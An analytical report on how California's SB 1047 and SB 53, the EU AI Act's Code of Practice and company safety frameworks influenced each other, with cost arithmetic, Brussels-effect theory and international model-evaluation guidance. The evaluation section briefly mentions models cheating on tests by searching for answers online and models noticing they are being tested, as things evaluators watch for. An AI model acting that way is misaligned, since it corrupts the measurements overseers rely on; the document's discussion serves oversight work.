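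California reached the same requirement less directly. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 already required a safety protocol. According to the blogger thezvi in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the bill mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted." He then asked three senior academics to lead the working group that produced the California Report.

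Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was at first largely about whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In July 2025, after the working group had finished, he added a duty to write, follow and publish a safety protocol, which a California Legislature analysis attributes to the group's recommendations. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an Assembly committee then added capability thresholds, also citing the group. This brought the bill closer to the companies' own policies, which had used such thresholds from the start. SB 53 gave the framework legal force but left out the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

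### Why the thresholds parted

The EU's negotiators had the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order as a benchmark but chose 10^25. The most likely reason is that the two thresholds had different purposes. The three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 in May 2026 all came out in 2025, so the order applied to models that companies had yet to build. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so the EU's threshold covered it. At 10^26, the law's strictest duties would have applied to no known model.

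The AI Act's threshold is also a starting point. Bommasani and colleagues note that the regulator can consider other signs of risk, such as a model's size, its test results, or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to models that fall below the threshold.

California's legislators kept the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations but twice changed the test that went with it. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and models fine-tuned with more than 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The bill applied the 10^25 figure only to fine-tuning, so its presence in the AI Act as well is not a sign of European influence.

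A cost test has a weakness, because the price of computation changes. Take a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. It would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, so a developer would have to spread the work over many such chips:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 × 10^7 chip-hours

If chips rent for $2 an hour, training a model just over SB 1047's compute threshold costs about $139 million, and the bill would have covered it. If the price falls to $1, the same run costs $69 million and the bill would not have covered the model, though it would be just as dangerous.

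SB 53 replaced the cost test with one of $500 million in annual revenue. The California Report only partly supports this change. Bommasani and colleagues accept that a revenue exemption can protect start-ups, if legislators want that. But they advise against customary tests based on a developer's size, because small companies, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. They also recommend using training computation only as a first filter before closer scrutiny. SB 53 has no such second stage, since a developer's revenue does not measure the risks of its model. The working group therefore shaped the duties in SB 53 much more than the bill's coverage.

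### The people who worked on both

Four of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs also appear in the California Report.

| Expert | Role in the Code | Role in California |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, group 1 (transparency and copyright) | Lead writer of the California Report |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, group 4 (safety and security) | Member of the report's writing and editing group |
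| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, group 3 (safety and security) | Supporter of SB 1047; gave early feedback on the report |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, group 4 (safety and security) | Gave early feedback on the report |

CSIS gives Bommasani and Bengio as its examples of experts involved in both California and Europe. Bommasani had the larger role in California, but his European group did not draft the chapter with the safety framework, so he is better evidence for a shared approach to transparency than for a shared framework. Reuel, whom CSIS does not mention, is the closer link because she helped write the California Report and was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter.

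CSIS observes that Bengio began work on the Code shortly after the veto. Euronews (2024) reported his selection on 30 September, the day after the veto. However, applications were due by 25 August, so California's rejection of the bill was not why he turned to Brussels. He was working on both sides of the Atlantic at once, which fits the idea of parallel development better than CSIS's account does.

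Bengio also influenced California through the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which he led. Ninety-six experts wrote it, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The California Report builds directly on it and takes from it a list of risks for which evidence is growing, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The legislative analysis of SB 53 quotes "loss of control" from that list among its reasons for the bill. CSIS finds that SB 53 was also the first of the American bills to cover loss of control. The Code covers it too, but California could have taken the idea from the International Scientific Report without the Code.

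Britain also has a link to the Code. According to a Commission notice reproduced in Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Alexander Zacherl, a vice-chair of group 2, had helped build the technical team of Britain's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. The drafters therefore probably knew how British testers worked, but his role does not show that any particular measure came from them.

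The organisations overlapped too. CSIS reports that Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views in each place, and that many of the same civil society groups took part in both the Code and the state bills, some with money from the same philanthropic funders. Any government that consults such a small industry will hear from mostly the same firms. The overlap in civil society groups is more significant, because governments could have heard from many others.

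### Did the rules evolve together?

CSIS bases its argument for coevolution, rather than a Brussels effect, on this overlap of people and companies between late 2023 and 2025. The Californian and European work coincided closely.

| Date | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 (29th) | Work on the Code begins (30th) |
| November 2024 | | First draft of the Code (14th) |
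| February 2025 | SB 53 is largely a whistleblower bill | |
| March 2025 | Draft of the California Report (18th) | Third draft of the Code |
| June 2025 | Final California Report (17th) | |
| July 2025 | Wiener announces the expanded SB 53 (9th) | Final Code (10th) |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |

The best evidence for CSIS's account is the order of events in late 2024. SB 1047 contained a safety protocol before the Code's experts had published anything. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) dates their first draft to six weeks after the veto of SB 1047. Since the AI Act did not require a framework, California cannot have taken the basic idea from EU law. The wording of SB 53 also supports the account, because in July 2025 the bill still used SB 1047's term for the document, "safety and security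 protocol".

The dates from 2025 are less conclusive. Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor of SB 53, welcomed Wiener's amendments one day before the date given for the final Code in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The amendments as announced could not have copied the final text, but anyone drafting them could have read the third draft, which had been public for four months.

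Two later details might show European influence. The first is that the "protocol" had become a "frontier AI framework" by the time of a late analysis for the California State Assembly. The Code also uses the term "framework", but so do the Seoul commitments and several companies' policies. The second is the deadline for reporting incidents, which was 72 hours in SB 1047 but is 15 days in SB 53, the same as the longest of the Code's four limits. The match is suggestive, but two sets of drafters can easily choose the same round number, and companies in both places had reason to ask for more time.

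The public record points to the working group, rather than the European Code, as an influence on SB 53. Wiener told a committee that he had built parts of the group's report into the bill, according to a transcript from CalMatters. Firm evidence of European influence could include a bill analysis or a legislator's testimony naming the Code as the source of a clause. It could also include a distinctively European provision in the Californian text, such as the Code's coverage of large-scale manipulation, or letters from companies asking California to match what they had already accepted in Brussels.

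That record does not rule out an indirect route, because the working group studied European law closely. The California Report discusses the AI Act's rules on whistleblowers, training data and thresholds. It also recommends aligning standards across jurisdictions, to spare developers duplicate work and avoid a patchwork of rules. It advises that new transparency rules take account of existing ones, including those in other jurisdictions, and harmonise with them "where appropriate". The report also says that California must still protect its own residents, and expresses hope that the state's policy will serve as a blueprint elsewhere. At least some of the likeness was therefore deliberate, and influence could have run in both directions.

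CSIS also has a reason to play down the European part. It urges Washington to adopt a federal framework based on the state laws and tells the US government not to regard those laws as imported EU rules, which would make the proposal easier for an administration hostile to European regulation to accept. Still, the drafts support CSIS on the origin of the framework and the 10^26 threshold. They do not show whether California borrowed smaller details from the Code. CSIS does not trace any clause from one text to another through a particular person, so "coevolution" could describe almost any similarity between texts whose writers know each other.

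### How close the Code is to company practice

In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several published company frameworks with the safety and security measures in the Code. CSIS reports that they found the two had much in common and concluded that the emerging rules were coherent across countries. This supports the view that European drafters built on company practice but doesn't prove it, because companies could also have revised their frameworks as they followed the drafting of the Code.

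The finding seems to contradict CSET's judgement that the Code goes far beyond current practice. Both can be right if different companies follow different measures. Suppose five companies each follow two of ten measures, with no overlap. Someone looking for precedents would find all ten measures already in use, but each company would still have to adopt eight more.

The Initiative was connected to the drafting through Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the Code's group 2. She is the first author of another Initiative report, *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), and Campos is a co-author. They compare company frameworks with international standards for risk management and look for places where each could strengthen the other. Such researchers know the texts unusually well, but some of them also helped bring about the convergence they describe.

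### Does law based on company practice ask too little?

CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator" among the parties. One objection is that legislators who require only what companies already do turn the industry's preferences into law and make stronger rules harder to pass later. CSIS suspects a similar lock-in among the states, whose bills became more like SB 53 once it existed.

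California's record gives the objection considerable support. Besides its shutdown requirement, SB 1047 would have created a state board for frontier models and imposed duties on companies that provide computing power. SB 53 contains none of these provisions, and the late Assembly analysis calls it "much narrower than its predecessor." The legislature added mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the final changes also cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and removed a duty to report code theft. The removal of that duty may explain the gap in California's reporting rules for stolen model weights.

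The narrowing looks worse in light of Newsom's veto message, in which he objected to a law aimed only at the largest models. SB 53, which he signed, is also aimed at the largest models and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. It differs from the vetoed bill most clearly in requiring less of developers.

The European case fits the objection less well. Companies argued that the Code's provision on outside evaluation went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The provision survived with two exceptions. Consulting the industry therefore does not always reduce the rules to what companies already do, though the experts could ask for more in a voluntary code more easily than in a statute.

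Defenders of laws like SB 53 reply that a modest duty is worth having if it makes a voluntary promise enforceable. CSIS gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic made available only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it could find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic acted in line with the Seoul commitments, but no authority could have compelled it to, and another company might have released the model publicly. A statute also applies to companies that lag behind. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, so a rule that merely copied what those three do would still require a lot from the other four.

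The reply is stronger for procedure than for safety. If a developer promises in its framework to test for help with biological weapons and then skips the test, California's attorney general can now seek a penalty, whereas under the Seoul commitments the company would face only criticism. But SB 53 holds developers only to what they promise in their frameworks, and many promise little. SaferAI rated the risk management of every company that had published a framework as weak or very weak, with the best scoring 34 per cent. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to hold back Mythos unless the company's own framework did. Because a developer can now be fined for breaking a specific promise, its lawyers also have a reason to replace it with a vague one.

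## Why developers selling in several markets adopt common practices

A developer that keeps its safety framework vague because of California law will probably use the same document elsewhere, since it sells the same model in many countries and would rather do the work once. In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argued that this preference helps the EU export its standards without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. Companies follow EU rules in countries that do not require them (the *de facto* effect), and other governments pass similar laws, sometimes after lobbying by companies that already comply (the *de jure* effect).

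### Bradford's conditions, applied to frontier models

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions, and a jurisdiction has to meet all of them:

1. a large consumer market that companies cannot afford to leave
2. institutions with the capacity to regulate
3. the political will to write strict rules
4. a target that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital
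5. production that companies cannot divide between markets, or prefer not to

The European market is large enough that most developers want to keep selling there. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) puts Europe's share of Meta's revenue at roughly a quarter. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) says that the number of sellers also matters. If a few multinationals dominate a market, they can all adopt the strict rule without losing customers to a cheaper rival that ignores it. Google and Facebook, for example, both applied an EU code on online hate speech worldwide. The market for frontier models is similarly concentrated.

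Regulatory capacity is harder to judge. The AI Office meets the Code's signatories in a taskforce, which held its fourth session in July 2026. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports that the Office told companies there to expect checks on how people use a model after its release. The Office also said it would accept arguments based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, only in exceptional circumstances. Companies can build guidance this detailed into their procedures. But the same report treats the first fines as still to come, and Siegmann and Anderljung point out that without enforcement a company can ignore the rules even inside the EU, in which case it has no new practices to extend to other markets.

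The EU is stricter than the American states on only some duties. Bradford expects that when two equal powers set rival standards, "the more stringent regulator prevails," but here no single regulator is the strictest. A developer that met the strictest requirement on every point would follow the EU on weight security, California on publication and Illinois on audits. Siegmann and Anderljung made the simplifying assumption that a product that complies with EU law also complies with every other law, which has turned out to be false for frontier models.

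European consumers cannot easily avoid the EU AI Act's rules, because the Act covers foreign companies that sell to them and they are unlikely to move abroad for a better chatbot. Developers can avoid the rules more easily by leaving EU countries off their lists of supported regions, which doesn't require closing a factory or recalling stock.

Bradford considers the last condition, indivisibility, the most useful for analysis because it explains why companies follow one standard in some cases and several in others. She describes three kinds: legal, technical and economic. A merger is legally indivisible because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Some data systems are technically hard to separate by country. Economic indivisibility arises when a company could make two versions but would lose too much economy of scale. Training a frontier model is economically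 indivisible because a second training run costs about as much as the first. Selling the model is much easier to divide because the developer can choose the release date, the price and many of the features for each country.

### An early forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung published their analysis in August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal and had no rules written for general-purpose models. They thought a de facto effect was likely for some of these models, depending partly on whether the final law covered them. It would also depend on whether compliance required a change at the start of development, such as in pre-training, because a developer would then have to build two models to avoid applying that change everywhere (*early forking*). They expected the rules on risk management, record-keeping, transparency and cybersecurity to spread most easily.

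They also thought that Congress was unlikely to copy the EU and that American states, notably California, were more likely to. If enough states did so, companies might ask for a federal law. Much of this has happened. The EU added rules for general-purpose models, California passed a law, followed by New York and Illinois, and the leading developers now want federal regulation.

The forecast is less impressive as a test of the theory, because the predicted sequence has the states copying the EU. According to the drafting record, the state laws came mainly from Biden's executive order, the companies' own policies and Californian advisers, so the predicted events can occur without the predicted cause. Siegmann and Anderljung also doubted that the United States would adopt stricter rules than the EU. They were right about Congress, but the Illinois audit requirement is stricter. Anderljung later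 helped to write the Code as one of its vice-chairs.

### The company's choice as an inequality

Siegmann and Anderljung compare a company's profits outside the EU under two policies: selling the compliant product everywhere, or making a separate one for markets with laxer rules. Rearranged, their condition for a single worldwide practice is:

(R_free − R_strict) + (V_strict − V_free) < D + F

R_free and R_strict are the revenue the company would earn in the laxer markets without and with the strict rule. V_free and V_strict are the running costs of compliance there. D is the cost of maintaining two versions, and F is the fixed cost of meeting the laxer markets' own rules separately. The left side is the extra cost of applying the strictest rule everywhere, and the right side is the cost of keeping separate practices. Neither side includes the initial cost of meeting the EU's rule, because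 a company that sells in the EU pays it in any case.

An imaginary developer earns $1.2 billion a year outside the EU. All figures in the table below are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Duty in the strict market | Extra cost of applying it everywhere | Cost of keeping separate practices | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 6 | One practice |
| Security of model weights | 4 | 15 | One practice |
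| 30-day wait before release | 100 | 3 | Separate practices |
| Restriction on one feature | 40 | 2 | Separate practices |

Once a developer has assessed a model for one market, reusing the results in others takes little more than paperwork, whereas a lighter assessment for those markets would need its own staff. Weak security in one market would also undermine strong security in another, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Developers would have less reason to apply a waiting period everywhere. The AI Act does not impose one, but if it required a month's wait before launch, waiting everywhere would cost the developer a month's revenue outside the EU, while separate launch dates would cost very little. Switching off a feature only for European users likewise costs much less than removing it worldwide.

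A company's third option is to withhold the product from the strict market or release it there later. Suppose the same developer has a video tool that would earn $5 million in Europe in its first year, but compliance would cost $8 million. Launching at once would lose $3 million. If the developer waits six months, it would earn $2.5 million in the rest of the year. By then it could reuse compliance work from its main model, which would cut the cost to $2 million and leave a profit of $500,000. Delay is therefore the best choice, and until the tool launches in Europe, the strict rule doesn't affect it anywhere.

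The inequality predicts that developers' practices will converge across markets on duties that apply during development and diverge on duties that apply at release. Disclosure is an exception, because a document is published at release but readers everywhere can see it, even if only California requires it. Some duties during development, however, are so expensive that a company would rather fight them than adopt them worldwide.

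### Who signed the Code

Not all developers accepted the whole Code. In July 2025, Google said it would sign and OpenAI said it planned to, according to The Decoder's *Google and xAI sign EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach." Meta's director of international affairs said on 18 July that the company would not sign.

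According to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), a French law firm's briefing, companies that sign the Code are presumed to comply with the duties it covers, while the European Commission has said it will check other companies more strictly. Signing is therefore partly a way to reduce legal risk. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. This fits Mei and Broyde's argument that companies comply because breaking the rules is expensive. They accuse Bradford of treating compliance as agreement with European values. If they are right, common practices that depend on European law would weaken if the EU relaxed it.

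xAI's partial signature is informative about which duties companies resist. Copyright rules affect the material a developer can train on, and one training run produces the model for every market. A European limit on training data could therefore cost the developer licence fees or performance worldwide, while avoiding it would mean training a second model. Both sides of the inequality are large. The safety chapter also applies during development, but xAI had already made voluntary safety commitments at Seoul and would have to do similar work for California.

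Signatures on the Code alone do not establish a Brussels effect, because they concern how companies comply with European law. Most of the large American developers had safety policies before the Code existed. A better test would be whether a developer adopted a specific measure because of the Code and then applied it to models it sold only outside the EU.

### One framework or several

The theory should fit safety frameworks well, because the tests and safeguards behind them apply to the model itself. The documents can still differ. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. Writing a second document takes much less work than repeating a month of testing, so a company can have two frameworks and still run one safety programme.

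Outsiders cannot easily check whether developers follow common practices across markets, because signatories of the Code need not publish the full documents they send to the AI Office. A reader comparing the public documents might find differences that do not reflect what developers do in practice, or miss ones that appear only in the confidential versions.

Companies may also adopt common practices because of their home government. Meta refused to sign the European Code, but in September 2026 it joined Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in signing a voluntary White House accord on internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027.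 A company has only one board, so these arrangements will affect its work for every market. If Meta's oversight comes to resemble that of the Code's signatories, the cause may be the White House accord rather than the Code.

### Late and altered releases in Europe

Developers have often delayed or restricted their AI releases in Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator had raised concerns. Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 but kept them off European iPhones until the following spring, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Meta's 2024 licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 gave no rights to developers based in the EU.

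Meta's case matches the prediction especially well. The company trained one model and used the licence to keep it away from European developers, rather than training a more cautious model for Europe. The delays also fit Siegmann and Anderljung's warning that companies might launch elsewhere first.

These cases show that developers are able and willing to treat markets differently at release, but they are poor evidence that a duty to assess catastrophic risks would cause the same response. All three happened before the AI Act's duties for frontier models began in August 2025, and the Bard and Apple delays arose from data protection and competition law.

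### What privacy policies reveal

Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 AI providers in five countries. They compared successive versions sentence by sentence and matched the changes to product launches and regulators' actions. They found that the AI Act had left "only faint traces." Only the French provider Mistral cited it, in a supplementary document. EU data protection law, though, had influenced the vocabulary of providers as far away as China.

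The result is weak evidence against a Brussels effect from the AI Act, because privacy policies are unlikely to show one. They tell users what happens to their data, whereas the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models concern dangerous capabilities and security, so a developer could have reorganised its testing programme for the AI Office without changing its privacy policy. The collection also ended in August 2025, the month those duties began.

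The study is more useful as evidence of how companies adapt documents to different markets. OpenAI has a separate European privacy policy, and in February 2025 xAI moved its European privacy rights into an addendum. Companies have also made some passages general enough to use everywhere. OpenAI, for instance, replaced references to California's privacy act with "local law." Tao and colleagues see this as a way to keep up with many regional rules without constant rewriting. Counts of explicit references to a law would then understate its influence.

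The timing of the changes suggests that action against a particular company matters more than a new general policy. OpenAI explained its legal grounds for using personal data a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a European section nearly three months after Irish regulators went to court over the use of Europeans' data to train its Grok model. No visible burst of changes followed Biden's executive order. Tao and colleagues caution that such timing does not prove a cause, and the order was not mainly about consumer privacy. If the pattern holds for safety, though, the AI Office's first case against a developer may prompt more changes than the Act did when it began to apply.

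Companies also copy from each other's policies. Anthropic's policy has a clause about what happens when a user rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and xAI and Alibaba appear to have adapted it. Developers can therefore end up with the same wording without any regulator asking for it.

### Clauses that let one law count toward another

Legislators can make a common practice cheaper with an equivalence clause, under which compliance with one law counts toward compliance with another. Such a clause mainly reduces what Siegmann and Anderljung call verification costs, the costs of proving compliance. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a developer spends $3 million on testing and then $1 million on documents for each of four regulators. If all four accepted the same documents, the developer would prepare one set instead of four and save $3 million. Its testing costs would stay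 the same, because it needs to test only once in either case.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rule, and does so, also meets its Californian reporting duty. The clause covers only federal rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office cannot replace one to California.

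All three state acts also require large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards. This makes it easier to use the same standard in several documents, but citing a standard does not exempt a developer from any legal requirement.

The EU's main simplified way to show compliance with the Act is the Code, which is voluntary and gives no credit for compliance with American law. A company that has not signed could submit the tests behind its Californian framework as part of its evidence, but it would still have to show that they meet each European duty. Freshfields' *Compliance in a Global AI Market* therefore advises companies subject to both SB 53 and the AI Act to plan for the differences as well as the overlap. So far, companies avoid repeating work mostly because the work is similar across markets, and legal recognition of work done elsewhere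 helps little.

### Why regulated companies ask for common rules

A company that already follows a strict law has two reasons to want similar rules elsewhere. First, the new rules would cost it little, since it has already done most of the work, but would impose the full cost on competitors that have not. Suppose a developer already spends $20 million a year on European compliance. A matching American law might cost it another $1 million, while a rival that sells only in the United States would have to pay the full $20 million. Second, uniform rules would save it money, for example by replacing five different reporting deadlines with one.

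A company that wants to burden its rivals will favour a strict rule, while one that wants uniformity might accept a weak rule as long as it replaces the others. Siegmann and Anderljung expected AI companies to lobby for laws like the EU's. But they found the full sequence, from companies complying with a rule to another jurisdiction passing a similar law, demonstrated for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management. The sequence was more common for American and Californian rules.

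In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading developers published plans for regulation within five weeks: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three wanted the United States to lead and independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei went as far as proposing an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft, with the power to block a release. OpenAI has also called for AI-specific rules in Britain, with a central role for AISI, according to Mondaq.

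These plans only partly match what the theory predicts. A single American standard would be simpler for the three companies, which already face several different laws. But the plans go beyond the state laws in important respects, since no state act requires outside testing before release or lets an official block a model. The outside testing requirement is closer to the European Code, though companies had objected to a similar provision there a year earlier. Companies would not have needed to ask for new duties if they only wanted to extend their existing ones to their rivals.

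### The charge that such rules shut out rivals

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. He has said he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law, and warned that this could look like "moat digging," or creating barriers against new competitors. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety.

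AI Central's opinion piece *Incumbent Advantage* applies the charge to the White House accord, arguing that the signatories already had the safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight that the accord describes. If Congress later made these measures compulsory, the largest companies would already comply, while smaller developers and those that publish their model weights would have to start from scratch. The piece also points out that the accord's commitments are weaker than what the companies had demanded in public, which gives some reason to doubt how much they want strict rules.

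One reply is that the rules apply to very few companies. The three chief executives proposed to regulate only the most powerful models, and the state laws impose their main duties only on large developers. Compliance may also cost little compared with training. If it cost a hypothetical $8 million, it would add about 6 per cent to the $139 million cost of training a model just above the American threshold, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour.

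The same arithmetic makes the charge more serious in Europe. Training a model just above the EU's threshold takes a tenth of the computation and costs about $14 million, so the same $8 million would add more than half to that cost. The true proportion would be lower, because developers also pay for staff and failed experiments, and a small company's assessment might be cheaper. Still, a fixed cost is the greatest burden for a company that trains efficiently or has little revenue. Siegmann and Anderljung found only weak and inconclusive evidence from EU data protection law on whether such costs stifle innovation. Interviews with German start-ups gave no clear answer, while other researchers reported that the law favoured large companies.

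Legislators could exempt small developers, but that weakens the protection if one of them builds a dangerous model. A power to restrict access creates a further problem for developers that publish their weights because, unlike companies that sell access through their own servers, they cannot withdraw a model once others have downloaded it.

The antitrust waiver needs separate treatment because an agreement among the leading developers to slow down could reduce competition even without new regulation. Governments could make the rules less burdensome for smaller companies, without lowering the safety standard, by paying for their tests or publishing tools that anyone can use. The largest developers' response to such a proposal would be better evidence of their motives than their general support for regulation.

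## How government institutes build common methods for testing models

Some governments already publish free testing tools that small developers can use. AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are programs that put questions to a model, record the answers and help score them. Two institutes can run the same program on the same model and get different results, because each chooses its own tasks, settings and scoring rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links government testing bodies in nine countries and the EU, is trying to make these choices more consistent. In July 2026 it published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

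### What two institutes have to agree on

A test result depends on at least seven choices, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to record or report most of them.

| Choice | How a difference can change the result |
|---|---|
| Task set | One institute's tasks may be harder, or the model may have seen them in training |
| Prompts and tools | A clearer instruction, or the ability to run code, can bring out a skill the model would not otherwise show |
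| Model version and host | Companies that host the same model may compress it or limit how much text it can take in |
| Safeguards on or off | With safeguards on, a refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Number of attempts | Each extra attempt is another chance to succeed |
| Scoring rule | Graders may disagree about an answer that is partly right or partly harmful |
| Reporting of uncertainty | Without a margin of error, readers cannot tell a real difference from chance |

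NAAIMES says that evaluators should always judge answers in the same way, but may vary the prompts and settings if they want to find the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. However, an evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score rises may end up with one that works only on the questions used to tune it. The guidance therefore suggests tuning prompts on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and reporting the score on the rest, which the evaluator has not looked at.

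Whether to leave a model's safeguards on depends on the purpose of the test. Testing with them on shows what an ordinary user could get from the product, while testing with them off comes closer to showing what a thief could do with stolen weights. Two institutes that test the same model differently could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about it.

The number of attempts and the choice of tools can be just as decisive. Suppose that two institutes give a model the same 100 hacking tasks, and both regard a score of 50 per cent as dangerous. On any single attempt, the model has a 90 per cent chance of solving each of 20 easy tasks and a 20 per cent chance of solving each of 40 harder ones. It can never solve the other 40. If a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the chance of solving it in *k* independent attempts is:

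1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt. With one attempt per task, the expected score is 20 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.2 = 26 per cent. With ten attempts, the chance of solving each harder task rises from 20 to 89 per cent, and the expected score rises to 56 per cent. Suppose a tool for running code raises the chance of solving each harder task to 50 per cent per attempt.

| Expected score | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
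|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 26% | 47% | 56% |
| With the tool | 38% | 59% | 60% |

An institute that allows the model one attempt would place it below the threshold, with or without the tool, while an institute that allows ten would place it above. Neither is mistaken, because allowing many attempts better shows what a criminal who can fail repeatedly without being noticed could do with the model, while allowing only one better shows whether a company can rely on it at work.

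The result of 47 per cent also needs a margin of error. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points. The true figure could plausibly be between 37 and 57 per cent, so the test cannot show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

### A network that turned to measurement

The network began with a statement that ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul in May 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration. Here’s what should happen next*. By then, the United States had agreed separately with the EU and the UK to develop testing tools together. The network started work that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

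Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, urged the new network to seek consensus on standards, particularly for safety frameworks. The network has concentrated on measurement instead. In December 2025 its members dropped the name "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" and Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American and British institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the American change as part of a shift away from safety under President Trump. His administration may find it easier to stay in a network devoted to measurement than in one devoted to safety, but agreement on a narrower subject is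 also less valuable.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose beforehand, make their tests repeatable, report uncertainty and consider different languages. They had not settled how flexible a standard report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it. The latter question affects whether test results can be compared, because a chatbot with filters can behave very differently from the same model without them.

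The July guidance turns these principles into working instructions for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who are independent of the developer. Besides the choices about prompts and settings, it recommends that they:

- check an automated grader, usually another language model, against human judgements on a sample of answers
- keep full records of each test, including the software version and the prompts
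- look for cheating, such as a model that searches for the answers online
- report any sign that the model has noticed it is being tested
- compare early results with published scores, in case the host is running a weakened copy

A second institute could use such records to find out why its result differed, even if it could not reproduce the test exactly.

The guidance covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out the design of new tests, attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they could not do otherwise. Institutes need these methods to judge whether a model could help a novice make a weapon or could carry out a cyberattack by itself. The agreement is therefore more detailed on routine testing than on the severe risks that frontier laws address. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in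 AI measurement* (2026) says the members will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

Secrecy will make the harder tests difficult to standardise. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold dangerous details, such as the questions in tests on biological weapons. Publishing them could help an attacker and let developers train models on the answers. Institutes could share the questions privately, but then outsiders could not check whether the results were comparable.

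### What the joint tests found

The American and British institutes were the first to test frontier models together before release. They published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, and another on OpenAI's o1 in December. The network ran its two larger exercises in 2025, and the reports on those exercises don't list the United States among the participants.

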